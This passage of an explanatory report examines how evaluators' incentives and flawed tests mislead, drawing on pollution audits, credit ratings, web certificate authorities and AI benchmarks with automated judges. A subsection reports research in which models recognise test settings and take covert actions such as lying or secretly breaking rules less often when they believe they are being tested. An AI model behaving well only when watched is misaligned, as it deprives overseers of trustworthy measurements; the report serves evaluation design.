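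Late in the second year, the colleges also back-checked some plants still under the old system. Auditors had reported that 93% of these plants met the limit for airborne particles, but the back-checks found 59% of them over it. Auditors had placed 73% of plants between 75% and 100% of the limit, while the back-checks placed 19% there. Across all pollutants, 29% of audit readings falsely showed compliance. The new system cut false reports of compliance by about 80%.

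These results allow a rough estimate of the auditors' discriminating power. Under the old system, the back-checks found 55.7% of readings within the limits, while the auditors reported about 84.5%. Even if the auditors passed every clean reading, they must have passed about 65% of the dirty ones, so their power was at most 0.35. Under the new system, the figures were about 61.5% and 66.9%, so their power was at most 0.86.

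Audit firms that worked under both systems at once reported more pollution at the plants in the new one, so better auditors do not explain the improvement. Those plants then cut their average pollution by 0.21 standard deviations, mainly because the dirtiest plants, which faced the harshest penalties, polluted less. The share of readings within the limits hardly changed.

The researchers introduced most of the changes together, so they could not measure the effect of each one. Reported pollution jumped when accuracy pay began in the second year, which suggests that the pay helped, but the researchers had not randomised its timing. They also argue that the changes depend on each other. Without back-checks, a plant could bribe its assigned auditor, and if plants still chose their auditors, a reputation for leniency would still attract clients.

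Credit ratings would be harder to reform this way. A back-checker in Gujarat usually repeated a reading within a couple of weeks, using the same methods. Nobody could check a 2006 mortgage rating that quickly, because its accuracy depended on years of payments. Random assignment would have stopped banks from shopping for ratings, but if all three agencies expected house prices to keep rising, a bank would have received much the same grade from any of them.

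### What changed after 2010

The main US response was the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010. It limited what else agencies could sell to the companies they rated and required federal regulators to remove references to credit ratings from their rules. But it did little to change the practice of issuers paying for their own ratings, as Insurance Journal reported in April 2011.

A Senate subcommittee spent two years investigating Moody's and S&P. It called inaccurate AAA ratings "a key cause of the financial crisis", according to HousingWire's *Credit ratings agencies a ‘key cause’ of the financial crisis*, and proposed that the SEC rank agencies by their accuracy. The subcommittee also blamed the sudden mass downgrades for triggering the collapse in mortgage securities. Withdrawing a judgment can therefore cause its own harm when many people have relied on it.

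In 2008, New York's attorney general reached an agreement with the rating agencies that they would be paid upfront. An agency presumably then had less money to lose by giving a disappointing assessment. In 2013, however, Duflo and colleagues knew of no enacted reform that had fundamentally changed the incentives of third-party auditors.

### Testing an evaluator's incentives

The questions below apply to any evaluator, including one that tests AI models and depends on the developer for access as well as money. The answers to the first four should be in the contract. The others require checking the evaluator's past verdicts or the rules it operates under.

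| Question | Warning sign | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the evaluator? | The client can go elsewhere after hearing the likely verdict | Banks could pay a small fee and leave |
| Who sees an unfavourable verdict? | Only the client does | Investors did not see refusals |
| Does the fee cover the work? | The price is below the cost of the measurements | Gujarat audits cost 40,000 rupees and sold for 24,000 |
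| Does anyone repeat the work? | Nobody does, or the evaluator knows which cases they will repeat | Gujarat before the experiment |
| How much income depends on this kind of client? | Losing them would threaten the business | Structured securities provided 44% of Moody's revenue |
| Where do the verdicts fall? | Many sit just inside the limit | 73% of Gujarat's particle readings did |
| Which way do departures from the method go? | Mostly in the client's favour | 84% of CDO adjustments went upward |
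| Must people use the verdict? | They need the label even if they doubt it | Banks needed less capital for AAA securities |

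## Limiting and withdrawing delegated trust: web certificates

An evaluator with no reason to please its client can still be careless, or hand part of its job to someone less competent. Anyone who relies on it needs a way to limit the damage. Browser makers have worked on this problem for decades, because a browser has to check whether a site that looks like a bank's belongs to the bank.

### How a browser accepts a site

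Browsers use digital certificates for this. A certificate is a file that ties a name, such as example.com, to a public key. The holder of the matching private key can make digital signatures that anyone can check with the public key but nobody else can forge. A company called a certificate authority signs the certificate after checking that the applicant controls the name.

1. The browser maker compiles a root store, a list of root certificates from authorities it has vetted. Each root certificate contains an authority's public key. Google's *Chrome Root Program Policy, Version 1.8* (2026) requires these authorities to pass an audit every year.
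2. The authority uses its root's private key to sign an intermediate certificate, which allows a second key to sign on its behalf. The authority may keep that second key or let another company run it.
3. The holder of the intermediate's key signs the site's certificate.
4. When someone visits the site, the site sends its own certificate and the intermediate one. The browser checks the site certificate's signature with the intermediate's key and the intermediate's signature with the root's key, and looks for the root in its store. It also checks the name and the expiry date, and the site proves that it holds the private key. Many browsers also ask the authority whether it has revoked the certificate, meaning cancelled it early.

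If all these checks succeed, the page loads and the user notices nothing. The root certificate anchors the chain because the browser accepts it without consulting a further judge. Signatures remove nearly all the losses of relaying because the browser can verify each signature exactly. The weak points are where one party vouches for another. The user relies on the browser maker to choose good authorities, and the browser maker relies on auditors.

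### Does trust pass down the chain?

The relation "taller than" is transitive because if A is taller than B, and B is taller than C, then A is taller than C. In *Why isn't trust transitive?*, Christianson and Harbison (1997) argued that trust is not transitive and that designers of secure systems should not assume it is. They warned against "unintensional transitivity", in which B can in effect add to the things A trusts without A's consent, and sometimes without A's knowledge.

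*Living in an Impossible World* (Christianson, 2013) gives an everyday example. Bob honestly recommends Carol's garage to Alice, and he is right to trust Carol with his own car. But Carol takes special care of his car because she would like to go out with him, so Alice gets worse service.

He also sets out a proof that trust is transitive, to show where the proof fails. Alice trusts Bob about a statement if she would believe it when he told her. Suppose she trusts Bob, knows that Bob trusts Carol, and hears Carol make the statement. Bob would believe the statement if he knew Carol had made it. Alice considers Bob competent, so she should believe whatever he would believe, and therefore she should believe Carol.

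This proof doesn't depend on Bob being honest, so it would also work if he were a liar. The mistake is to assume that Carol's words mean the same thing to Bob as to Alice. In a counterexample adapted from the 1997 paper, Carol keeps a backup of Bob's secret key. She gives Alice a number and asks her to tell Bob that it is his key. Bob knows from a private arrangement that this message means Carol has destroyed the key. Alice falsely believes that the number is Bob's key, although Bob has told her nothing and was right to trust Carol.

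The argument shows that Alice need not trust Carol, but Alice may still depend on her. Christianson separates trust from reliance. If Alice relies on Bob and Bob relies on Carol, Alice relies on Carol whether she knows it or not. The argument is therefore most useful as a requirement for designers, who should let Alice see and refuse each addition to the chain.

A recent case shows how easily an addition can go unnoticed. In *Missing Prior Notification and Approval for a Cross-Certificate*, the Japanese authority SECOM describes creating a new root that was not in Chrome's root store. In April 2025 SECOM used an older root, which was in the store, to sign a certificate for the new one. Chrome then accepted everything beneath the new root, including two intermediates run by another company, Japan Registry Services.

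SECOM had asked Google about the plan beforehand but had not mentioned those intermediates. Google replied that SECOM did not need approval because, as far as Google understood, SECOM owned everything involved. Google discovered the problem 16 months later. By then Japan Registry Services had issued nearly 54,000 site certificates that Chrome would accept. SECOM found no faults in the certificates but concluded that an authority must review each new intermediate as a change to the whole network of trust.

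### One failure among 150 authorities

Any authority in the root store can normally issue a certificate for any site. Even if a bank chooses its own authority carefully, an attacker can use a false certificate from a different one. Christianson found a similar problem in a tree of authorities that fetch keys from one another, where every client must trust every authority. He called the result "hopelessly risky".

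Suppose, with invented figures, that a root store contains 150 authorities, that each has a serious failure once in 1,000 years on average, and that they fail independently. The chance of at least one failure in a given year is

1 − 0.999^150 = 0.14,

or about one failure every seven years. Each authority is extremely reliable by ordinary standards, but the user depends on all of them at once. With 50 authorities instead of 150, the chance would be about 5%. The attacker is in a similar position to a bank shopping for a credit rating, since one lenient or careless authority is enough.

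Real failures are not fully independent, because one attacker may target several authorities. In March 2011 an intruder obtained false certificates from the authority Comodo and left a distinctive phrase behind. Investigators found the same phrase at DigiNotar a few months later.

### DigiNotar

Dutch notaries set up DigiNotar in 1998. It issued certificates for websites, legally binding electronic signatures and Dutch government services. *Black Tulip* (Hoogstraaten, Prins and colleagues, 2012), a report for the security company Fox-IT, reconstructs the break-in at DigiNotar. Fox-IT worked first for DigiNotar and then for the Dutch interior ministry.

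The intruder entered DigiNotar's public web servers on 17 June 2011, reached the protected part of the network on 1 July, and issued the first false certificate on 10 July. DigiNotar had a daily test that compared its certificates with its office records, but the test had stopped working. When staff restored it on 19 July, they discovered the false certificates. DigiNotar revoked those it found and hired a security firm to investigate. By the end of July it believed it had contained the problem, and did not tell the public.

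It had missed a certificate for Google's sites. In August an attacker used this certificate to pose as Google, probably by corrupting the directories that computers use to find sites. Visitors' browsers accepted the certificate as valid and showed no warning. Fox-IT counted 298,140 internet addresses that had encountered the false certificate, 95% of them in Iran. This count is only a rough guide to the number of people affected, since several can share an address. The attacker could probably read visitors' email and may have captured their passwords.

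Chrome users did receive a warning, because Google had built an extra check for its own sites into the browser. On 28 August one user asked about the warning on a Google support forum, and DigiNotar revoked the certificate the next day, 50 days after the intruder had created it.

Fox-IT found that the intruder had controlled all eight of the servers that issued certificates. It identified 531 false certificates but could not rule out others. The intruder had also tampered with DigiNotar's logs, which were kept on the same servers. According to the interim report *DigiNotar Certificate Authority breach* (Prins, 2011), the false Google certificate was missing from the company's records. When a browser checked whether a certificate was still valid, the standard reply for an unknown one was "good". Fox-IT had DigiNotar change that reply to "revoked" on 1 September.

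PricewaterhouseCoopers (PwC) had certified that DigiNotar's system for issuing certificates complied with two European standards, and the Dutch Accreditation Council supervised the firms that did such audits. When someone on a Mozilla mailing list asked whether DigiNotar had a current audit at the time of the attack, Wilson (2011), who kept Mozilla's list of authorities, cited PwC's certification.

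But Prins found that one username and a weak password gave access to every certificate server, though the servers were physically very well protected. He also found outdated software on the public web servers and no antivirus protection on the servers he examined. According to Frantzen's *DigiNotar looses their accreditation for qualified certificates* (2011), the Dutch telecoms regulator later found that DigiNotar had broken one of the two standards on quite a few points.

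In an earlier PwC audit report on DigiNotar, de Bruijn (2008) warned that errors or fraud might go undetected and that the conclusions might not hold in future. Such warnings do not reach users who see only whether the browser accepts a site. The security firm that regularly tested DigiNotar underestimated the damage, naming only two compromised certificate servers in its report of 27 July.

Within days of the attack becoming public, the Dutch government withdrew its trust in DigiNotar on 3 September, and most browser makers that had not already done so followed. The regulator ended DigiNotar's registration on 14 September, and a court declared the company bankrupt on 20 September. Because nobody could reliably tell its genuine certificates from false ones, honest customers had to replace theirs. Most of DigiNotar's remaining public certificates stayed in force until 1 November.

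### What each remedy fixes

An authority can write a path-length limit into an intermediate certificate, stating how many more intermediates may follow it. A limit of zero allows the holder to sign certificates for sites but not to create another authority. This would not have stopped the intruder at DigiNotar, who needed only ordinary site certificates. The limit also applies regardless of who runs the intermediates, so it could not have separated SECOM's own from the other company's. Google therefore requires an authority to give three weeks' notice and wait for approval before issuing a certificate that would bring another company's intermediates into Chrome's trust. It also tells authorities not to assume that trust transfers when a business changes ownership.

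Limiting the names an authority can sign for reduces the harm it can do. An intermediate certificate can, for example, restrict its holder to names ending in .nl. If DigiNotar had been limited this way, browsers that enforced the limit would have rejected the false Google certificate. None of the websites on Fox-IT's list of false certificates had a Dutch address. But an authority that sells to customers worldwide would lose most of its market under such a limit.

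Browser makers have had more success limiting the purposes a root certificate can serve. Chrome is phasing out roots that are used for anything besides identifying websites, such as signing documents or software. This should keep a mistake in one line of business from affecting another.

Public logs make certificates harder to issue in secret. According to Cloudflare's *Addressing the unauthorized issuance of multiple TLS certificates for 1.1.1.1* (2025), the DigiNotar break-in prompted the creation of Certificate Transparency, in which several independent organisations keep public logs of certificates. Many browsers now reject a certificate unless it comes with proof that at least two logs have recorded it. Since June 2026, Google has required authorities to log a preliminary version of each certificate before issuing the final one.

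An attacker who wants to fool these browsers must therefore put the false certificate in a public log. The domain's owner can then find it, although the logs do not stop it from being issued. In 2011 Google had no such log to check, and DigiNotar's own records did not contain the false Google certificate.

Shorter lifetimes don't prevent attacks, but they reduce the damage when revocation fails or nobody notices a problem. If DigiNotar's certificates had lasted only 30 days, the one issued on 10 July would have expired on 9 August. The intruder was still active until about 24 July and could have made a newer one, but that would have expired by 23 August, so the attack on Google's users would have ended at least six days earlier.

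Google also removes roots whose keys are more than 15 years old, and Mozilla's *CA/Root CA Lifecycles* sets the same limit for roots trusted for websites. An authority that wants to continue must apply with a newer key, which gives the browser maker a regular chance to reassess it.

### Removing an authority without breaking the web

Removal from the root store is the strongest penalty, since an authority can hardly sell certificates that browsers reject. But immediate removal also harms the authority's customers, and a browser maker may hesitate to break thousands of sites. Sudden mass downgrades of mortgage securities did similar harm in the financial crisis.

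Google now usually sets a cut-off date. Chrome rejects certificates that the public logs recorded after that date, but still accepts earlier ones until they expire. An authority could write a false date on a certificate, but it can't change the timestamp from an independent log.

| Authority | Cut-off for new certificates in Chrome | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Entrust | November 2024 | Six years of unmet commitments after incidents |
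| Chunghwa Telecom and Netlock | 31 July 2025 | Repeated compliance failures and broken promises to improve |
| DigiCert, three roots | 1 July 2026 | Rule that roots must serve websites only |
| Firmaprofesional | 30 September 2026 | Missed the deadline for the same rule |

The reasons for the first two rows come from Google's *Upcoming change for Entrust CAs included in the Chrome Root Store* and *Sustaining Digital Certificate Security* (2025). Google acted on the authorities' records of handling smaller failures, and neither notice alleges a break-in like DigiNotar's. Mozilla also stopped trusting new Entrust certificates, and its *Upcoming April 2026 NSS Root Store Changes* announced that it would withdraw website trust from two Entrust roots altogether. DigiCert had done nothing wrong, but its *Google Chrome Root Removal* (2026) told customers of three older roots which certificates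 they might have to replace.

Firmaprofesional's *Chrome Root Progam Policy* (2026) shows that a written assurance can fail to prevent a violation. The Spanish authority twice confirmed to Google that it had read the policy and intended to comply. It planned to move to new roots but never tied the plan to Google's deadline, and seven of its intermediates still broke the rule when the deadline passed. Google noticed less than a month later.

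A cut-off date suits an authority that has become unreliable. It would not have been enough for DigiNotar, because the false certificates already existed.

### How failures now come to light

In September 2025, people reading the public logs found certificates that Fina, a Croatian certificate authority, had issued for 1.1.1.1, the address of a Cloudflare service that millions of devices use to look up websites. Fina had issued twelve such certificates since February 2024 without Cloudflare's permission. It said they were for internal testing and that someone had entered the wrong address.

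A post about the certificates appeared on the forum Hacker News on 1 September. Cloudflare then received two direct reports but misfiled both. On 3 September, *Incident Report* (Zhang, 2025) described the certificates on a public mailing list, and Cloudflare replied within about half an hour. Microsoft, whose root store included Fina, began blocking them that night. Fina had revoked them all by the next morning. Other readers searched the logs and soon found more suspect Fina certificates, including one for an address assigned to Oracle.

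Cloudflare found no sign that anyone had misused the certificates. Google, Mozilla and Apple had never included Fina in their root stores, so their users were safe by default. Fina said it had destroyed the private keys, but Cloudflare could not verify this.

The response was much quicker than in 2011, but discovery was slower. DigiNotar's false certificate for Google became public after seven weeks, while Fina's first certificate for 1.1.1.1 went unreported for 18 months. Cloudflare runs a certificate log and sells a service that alerts customers to unauthorised certificates, but its alerts did not cover numerical addresses. It also received too many alerts to review by hand and had not switched them on for all its own domain names. It was lucky that Fina had logged the certificates at all, because most programs that use the 1.1.1.1 service don't require logging.

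Authorities also have to report their own failures in public, however small. For example, Let's Encrypt's *2026.08.10 CPS missing root program attestation* (2026) disclosed that the authority had missed a deadline for adding a statement to a policy document. Such reports let browser makers see how an authority handles a small mistake before it makes a serious one.

### Rules for other chains

The same measures could apply to a government that approves evaluators of AI models:

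- Approve each evaluator for a stated kind of test. A firm that is good at measuring hacking ability should not be able to certify that a model is safe in every respect.
- State whether the evaluator may pass work on, and to whom. The evaluator should name every subcontractor and get approval before using a new one, and should report any change of ownership.
- Record every evaluation in a public register before it starts. A developer that dislikes the likely verdict and goes to another evaluator will then leave a trace, which banks shopping for credit ratings did not. Someone outside the evaluator must have the time and the money to read the register.
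- Let approvals expire, and re-examine the evaluator before renewing them.
- Decide in advance what will cost an evaluator its approval, and how the withdrawal will work. For poor work, the government could refuse new reports from a set date while others recheck the old ones. For fraud, it should reject the old reports immediately.

The threat of removal is believable only if someone else can do the work. Cloudflare reported that Entrust continued to supply customers with certificates from another authority, SSL.com. Firmaprofesional switched to DigiCert. A government with only two or three capable evaluators might keep a poor one because it had no replacement.

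### Identity is easier to check than competence

These rules work well on the web partly because it is simple to check whether an applicant controls a site. An authority can give the applicant a random code and see whether it appears on the site. A computer can do this in seconds, and a second authority could repeat the check. No comparable test shows whether an evaluator is competent or an AI model is safe.

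False certificates are also easy to recognise once someone looks. Cloudflare knew that it had never asked Fina for a certificate. But if a public register showed that an evaluator had approved a dangerous model, readers might not know that the approval was wrong.

A certificate also leaves out most of what a user might want to know. A fraudster can get a valid certificate for a site he controls, because the authority vouches only for who runs the site, not for their honesty.

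The web relies on judgments of competence only when auditors and browser makers assess the authorities. Those judgments failed in the case of DigiNotar, although the signatures worked as designed. Browser makers now have better evidence, because outsiders can find an authority's mistakes in the logs and watch how it responds. An AI evaluator's mistakes are much harder to see, so a clean record would be weaker evidence of its competence.

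## Checking the tests and the automated judges

An honest and competent evaluator can still report a wrong result, because the test it relies on may be flawed. Most tests of AI models are benchmarks, fixed sets of questions or tasks that every model receives. Each question has a key, the answer that counts as correct, and a model's score is the share of its answers that match. Evaluators rarely work through the questions themselves, so they rely on whoever wrote them and, for open-ended answers, often on an automated judge too.

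### What a wrong key does to a score

Suppose 5% of a test's keys are wrong. A system that answers every question correctly will score 95%, because it loses a mark wherever the key is wrong. It can only score higher by matching some of the errors. In general,

score = (1 − e) × a + e × m,

where e is the share of wrong keys, a is the share of the other questions that the system gets right, and m is how often it gives the same wrong answer as a faulty key. If e is 5%, a system that scores 97% must have matched at least 40% of the faulty keys. It may have seen them in training, or it may make the same mistakes as the people who wrote them.

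Wrong answer keys also hide progress near the top of the scale. If 5% of the keys are wrong and neither of two systems matches any of them, a system with a true error rate of 2% will score 93.1% and one with a true error rate of 1% will score 94.05%. The second makes half as many mistakes but loses only 14% fewer marks. A test is saturated when the best systems score too close to its ceiling for it to distinguish them, and wrong keys put that ceiling below 100%.

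Test makers who want hard questions often keep only those that existing models get wrong. This raises the share of questions with wrong answer keys, since a model nearly always "fails" such a question. Suppose, with invented figures, that 5% of the submitted questions have wrong keys, and that models fail 95% of these and 20% of the rest. Questions with wrong keys will then make up 20% of those kept. If the models are better and fail only 5% of the questions with correct keys, those with wrong keys will make up half.

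### Three benchmarks that needed repair

In SWE-bench Verified, a model must fix faults in open-source software. It is given the code and a description of the fault, but not the automatic tests that will grade its repair. When OpenAI created the benchmark in 2024, three software engineers reviewed each of 1,699 tasks from an older version, and OpenAI kept 500. The research group Epoch AI estimated that 5% to 10% of those tasks were still faulty (Epoch AI, *SWE-bench Verified*).

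OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 tasks that its model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and they found serious faults in 59.4% of the tasks. In 35.5% of the audited tasks, the tests required details that a correct repair didn't need. One task required a function named `get_annotation`, which the description never mentioned. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for behavior the description didn't mention. One description covered a single fault, while its tests covered three.

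About 82 of the 500 tasks were therefore faulty, and if they were all impossible, a perfect programmer would score about 84%. The best published score was 80.9%. But GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one of these, the tests required a parameter that was not in the description, and the model's written reasoning showed that it remembered the parameter from the software's release notes. Every leading model OpenAI examined could reproduce the original repair or the exact wording of some tasks. The benchmark thus failed correct repairs and rewarded models for having seen the answers. OpenAI stopped reporting scores on it, and Epoch AI now labels it "Flawed".

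Humanity's Last Exam (HLE) has 2,500 questions written by nearly 1,000 specialists, who competed for $500,000 in prizes, according to Epoch AI. The Center for AI Safety and Scale AI, which created the test, kept only questions that leading models had failed, then put them through two rounds of expert review. *HLE-Verified* (Zhai, Wang and colleagues, 2026) rechecked every question using outside specialists, repeated attempts by several models, and a final decision by the team's own experts at Alibaba. It accepted 668 questions unchanged, repaired 1,143 and listed 689 as uncertain.

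Eight models scored 7 to 10 percentage points higher on average on the revised exam, and 30 to 40 points higher on questions whose wording or answer key had been wrong. Some of this rise may come from the review method. If reviewers look hardest at questions where the models disagree with the key, they will fix more of the errors that lowered the models' scores than of the errors that raised them. The questions that reviewers did not accept unchanged were not all wrong, since serious ambiguity was enough to rule a question out.

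The exam's makers have produced their own refined version, HLE-Diamond, with 1,000 questions. The testing company Artificial Analysis (2026) adopted it in October 2026 and reported that Claude Opus 5.5 had the top score of 68%, with 78% on the reasoning questions and 58% on the knowledge questions. According to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking*, the questions are not private, and an AI model decides whether each answer matches the key. A score could therefore reflect memorised answers or the judging model's mistakes, even if the answer key is entirely correct.

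Epoch AI's mathematics benchmark, FrontierMath, had many errors although expert mathematicians wrote and vetted it. In May 2026, an AI-assisted review flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems, according to a notice on Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4*. By June, human reviewers had addressed errors in 42% of the problems. In Tier 4, the hardest part, they corrected 12 of the 50 problems and removed 7, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*. If the answer keys for all 19 were wrong, a perfect mathematician would have scored 62% on the original version, and a much higher score would have suggested that a model had seen the keys. OpenAI funded the benchmark and has exclusive access to part of it, which matters when comparing its models with others on FrontierMath.

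A test needs no answer key if a computer can check the answers. Epoch AI has assembled 68 mathematical problems for which models must write proofs in Lean, a language that lets a program check every step. But someone still has to translate each problem into Lean, and Epoch AI had an AI do this for 18 problems. A correct proof of a mistranslated problem would pass the check, and Epoch AI warns that errors may remain.

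### Can models find the wrong keys?

If several good models agree on an answer that differs from the answer key, the key may be wrong. EconoTimes' *Preprint Finds 63 Incorrect MMLU Answer Keys Among 69 Disputed Questions* (2026) describes such a check on MMLU, a widely used multiple-choice test. Liang Yue and Eric Vance ran 12 models from three companies on 5,406 questions. Of the 69 disputed keys, 63 were wrong, and the models' shared answer was right in 61 cases. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) reports a smaller check, which flagged questions that no more than one model had answered correctly and found two wrong keys in a high-school statistics exam with 25 multiple-choice questions.

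Other tests have produced less clear-cut results. In *From Small to Large* (2026), an AI auditor checked the answer keys of 612 medical questions without seeing how any model had answered them. A second reviewer then tried to defend each key the auditor had flagged. After this review, 125 questions remained flagged, but outright errors were rare. Of the 445 questions on which the four leading models disagreed, 60 remained flagged. Only 4 of those had a wrong key, while 39 were ambiguous or flawed and 15 had a second answer that was just as defensible. On 94 questions, at least eight of the twelve models agreed on an answer that differed from the key, and 59 of those questions remained flagged.

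Removing the flagged questions raised every model's score by two to three points but hardly changed their ranking. Faulty answer keys may therefore matter little to someone choosing the best model, but they matter more to a regulator who wants to know whether a model gives wrong medical advice 5% or 8% of the time.

Models often make the same mistakes, so their agreement on a different answer is weaker evidence that the answer key is wrong. When two models in *Auditing VLM Benchmarks from Existing Evaluation Runs* (2026) were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 64% to 74% of the time, compared with 26% to 27% by chance. *LLMs as a Jury* (2026) describes a chemistry question whose key gives an energy per gram. All four models gave the energy per mole because that is the usual convention. Checking only the questions where models dispute the key also misses wrong keys that the models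 agree with. To find those, a person has to work out the answers to a random sample of questions without looking at the key.

### When capabilities outgrow the tests

Repairing a test helps only briefly if models soon answer everything in it. METR measures its tasks by the hours of skilled human work they require, so each harder set takes people longer to attempt. In November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the capabilities relevant to AI research were improving rapidly and getting harder to measure.

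A computer can check whether a program runs, but not whether a research idea is worth pursuing. METR therefore added tasks that require judgment. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), models had to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff considered none of the results useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Results on such tasks depend on human judges instead of an answer key, so somebody should check the judges too.

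A high score can also conceal unreliable performance. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 simple questions, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions came in groups of four closely related versions. The five best models were right 96% to 98% of the time on a single attempt, but their average fell to 85.8% when they had to be right across repeated attempts and all the versions in a group. The lower figure matters more to a hospital that will ask a model similar questions thousands of times.

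### Models that recognise a test

Tests of honesty and safety can also mislead because a model may behave well only when it thinks it is being tested. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025), Needham and colleagues showed models about 1,000 transcripts, some from tests and some from real use. Given one randomly chosen transcript of each kind, the best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, would pick out the test about 83% of the time, compared with about 92% for people.

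Models behave differently when they recognise a test. In *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (2025), Schoen and colleagues at Apollo Research and OpenAI trained models not to take covert actions, such as lying or secretly breaking rules. Covert actions by o3 fell from 13% of test cases to 0.4%. But the models' written reasoning often mentioned that they might be in a test. When the researchers changed that reasoning, covert actions became less common if the models believed they were in a test and more common if they did not. The rate in ordinary use is therefore probably higher than 0.4%, though the experiment can't show by how much.

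Suppose, with invented figures, that a model recognises 80% of test cases as tests and behaves perfectly in them, but misbehaves in 5% of the cases it takes for real. It will misbehave in 1% of all the test cases, but in 5% of users' requests if it takes them all for real. More test cases of the same kind would only make the evaluator more certain of the wrong figure.

In Gujarat, the back-checks on pollution readings were unannounced, so plants could not prepare for them. The nearest equivalent for AI is to build test cases from records of real use and compare the model's behaviour in them with its behaviour after release. This becomes harder as models get better at detecting small signs that a case is artificial. If a model always behaves well when it detects signs of a test, an evaluator can't rule out that it behaves badly elsewhere.

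### Correcting a pass rate for the judge's mistakes

An automated judge can grade thousands of answers overnight, but like any other link it makes two kinds of error. Its true-pass rate and false-pass rate are the shares of right and wrong answers that it passes. If a model is right on a share θ of the questions, the judge will pass

observed = false-pass rate + (true-pass rate − false-pass rate) × θ.

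Solving this for θ gives

θ = (observed − false-pass rate) / (true-pass rate − false-pass rate).

Suppose a judge passes 95% of the answers that should pass and 30% of those that should fail. If it passes 80% of a model's answers, the model's real pass rate is (0.80 − 0.30)/(0.95 − 0.30), or about 77%. The correction is small because the two errors nearly cancel out. If the judge had passed only 40%, the real rate would be about 15%.

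The denominator is the judge's discriminating power. Dividing by 0.65 multiplies any error in the observed rate by about 1.5. If the judge has no discriminating power, the denominator is zero and the correction is impossible. A corrected rate above 100% or well below zero probably means the judge's rates do not apply to this model.

The judge's two rates have to come from a sample of answers that people have graded. If people find 100 wrong answers and the judge passes 30 of them, its false-pass rate could easily be anywhere from 0.21 to 0.39. The model's corrected pass rate is then anywhere from 80% to 73%, even if everything else is exact. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (Shen, Balashankar and colleagues, 2026) proposes estimating the model's rate and the judge's two rates together, while keeping the judge's rates within limits supported by the human grades. This cut the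 mean squared error by up to about 9% compared with simpler methods. Treating the answers separately according to the judge's confidence cut it by up to about 30%. The gains were largest when there were few human grades.

None of these methods helps if the evaluator measured the judge on a different model's answers. A stronger model's mistakes may be harder to spot than a weaker model's. If the judge in the example passed 50% of a new model's wrong answers instead of 30%, an observed rate of 80% would mean a real rate of 67%. The evaluator therefore needs human grades for answers from the model it is testing.

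### Judges that share the model's mistakes

A judge's false-pass rate can also depend on how similar the judge is to the model it is judging. Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, measured similarity by how much two models' mistakes overlap beyond what their accuracy alone would produce. Automated judges gave higher scores to models more similar to themselves, even after the researchers controlled for those models' actual accuracy. More capable models also tended to make more similar mistakes.

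In an invented example, two models are both right 70% of the time, and the judge passes 95% of the right answers from both. It also passes 30% of the first model's wrong answers and 50% of the second's, because the second model's reasoning is more like the judge's. The pass rates will be 75.5% for the first model and 81.5% for the second. The six-point difference comes entirely from the judge, and applying the same correction to both models would not remove it.

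A panel of judges does not necessarily solve this. In *Reliability, validity, and diagnostic evidence for multi-model LLM short-answer scoring* (2026), three AI models marked about 1,000 short answers. The table shows how often each model wrongly passed or failed an answer, and how well their combined score did.

| Judge | Wrongly passed | Wrongly failed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT | 77 | 77 | 154 |
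| DeepSeek | 86 | 73 | 159 |
| Qianwen | 44 | 125 | 169 |
| All three combined | 53 | 103 | 156 |

The combined score made two more mistakes than the best single judge. All three judges were wrong on the same 89 answers. If their errors had been independent, this would have happened on about four answers.

Telling a judge to think again also doesn't help much. *Unanimously Wrong* (2026) examined medical questions on which eight AI-generated answers all agreed. The agreed answer was wrong 13% to 22% of the time on three tests and 79% of the time on a much harder one. An instruction to play devil's advocate changed none of the 746 agreed answers. Providing documents that argued against the answer worked better, but changed only 14% to 26.5% of the wrong answers on the three easier tests, along with 3.3% to 5.5% of the right ones.

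### How much human grading can a judge replace?

An evaluator can combine a few human grades with many automated ones. People grade a random sample of answers, and the evaluator measures how far the automated judge's grades differ from theirs on average, then uses that difference to correct the judge's average over the other answers. If the judge predicts the human grades well, the evaluator needs a much smaller sample.

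In *Limits to Scalable Evaluation at the Frontier* (2024), Dorner, Nastl and Hardt prove that if the judge is no more accurate than the model it grades, no correction method can reduce the number of human grades required by more than half. This holds however many automated grades the evaluator collects.

The limit depends on the correlation ρ between the judge's grades and the human ones. With unlimited automated grades, the evaluator needs 1 − ρ² times as many human grades as without a judge. A correlation of 0.9 would reduce the number of human grades needed by 81%. But if the judge is no more accurate than the model, ρ² is at most one half, because the judge's own mistakes are at least as common as the mistakes it has to find.

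The table shows this calculation for a hypothetical case where the judge and the model are each right on 90% of yes/no questions, and the judge passes any answer it agrees with. Without a judge, the evaluator would need 1,000 human grades.

| Share of the judge's mistakes that the model also makes | Human grades needed |
|---|---|
| None | 556 |
| 10% (independent errors) | 610 |
| 50% | 802 |
| 100% | 1,000 |

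In the last row, the judge is right 90% of the time, but its grades are worthless because it agrees with every answer. Shared errors therefore remove the saving the theorem allows. In Dorner, Nastl and Hardt's experiments, the savings were smaller than the theoretical limit.

The theorem applies most directly to new models, which are often better than any available judge. It does not apply if the judge grades more accurately than the model answers, as a judge with a reliable answer key can. Other kinds of help may also make a weaker judge accurate enough. The theorem also assumes that people can supply correct grades. On questions that no human can answer, the evaluator has no such grades and cannot directly measure the judge's error rates.

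### Auditing a test before relying on it

The following audit is for someone deciding whether a test result can support a claim about a model. It requires access to the questions and the model's answers.

1. **Write down the claim and compare it with the tasks.** A score on multiple-choice medical questions does not show that a model gives safe advice to patients who describe their symptoms badly. If the claim is about reliability, ask each question several times and in several versions.
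2. **Check a random sample of keys.** Ask two qualified people to answer 100 questions before they see the keys, and to discuss every difference. If 5 of the keys are wrong, the true rate is probably between 2% and 11%. For programming tasks, check also whether the tests fail correct programs or pass bad ones.
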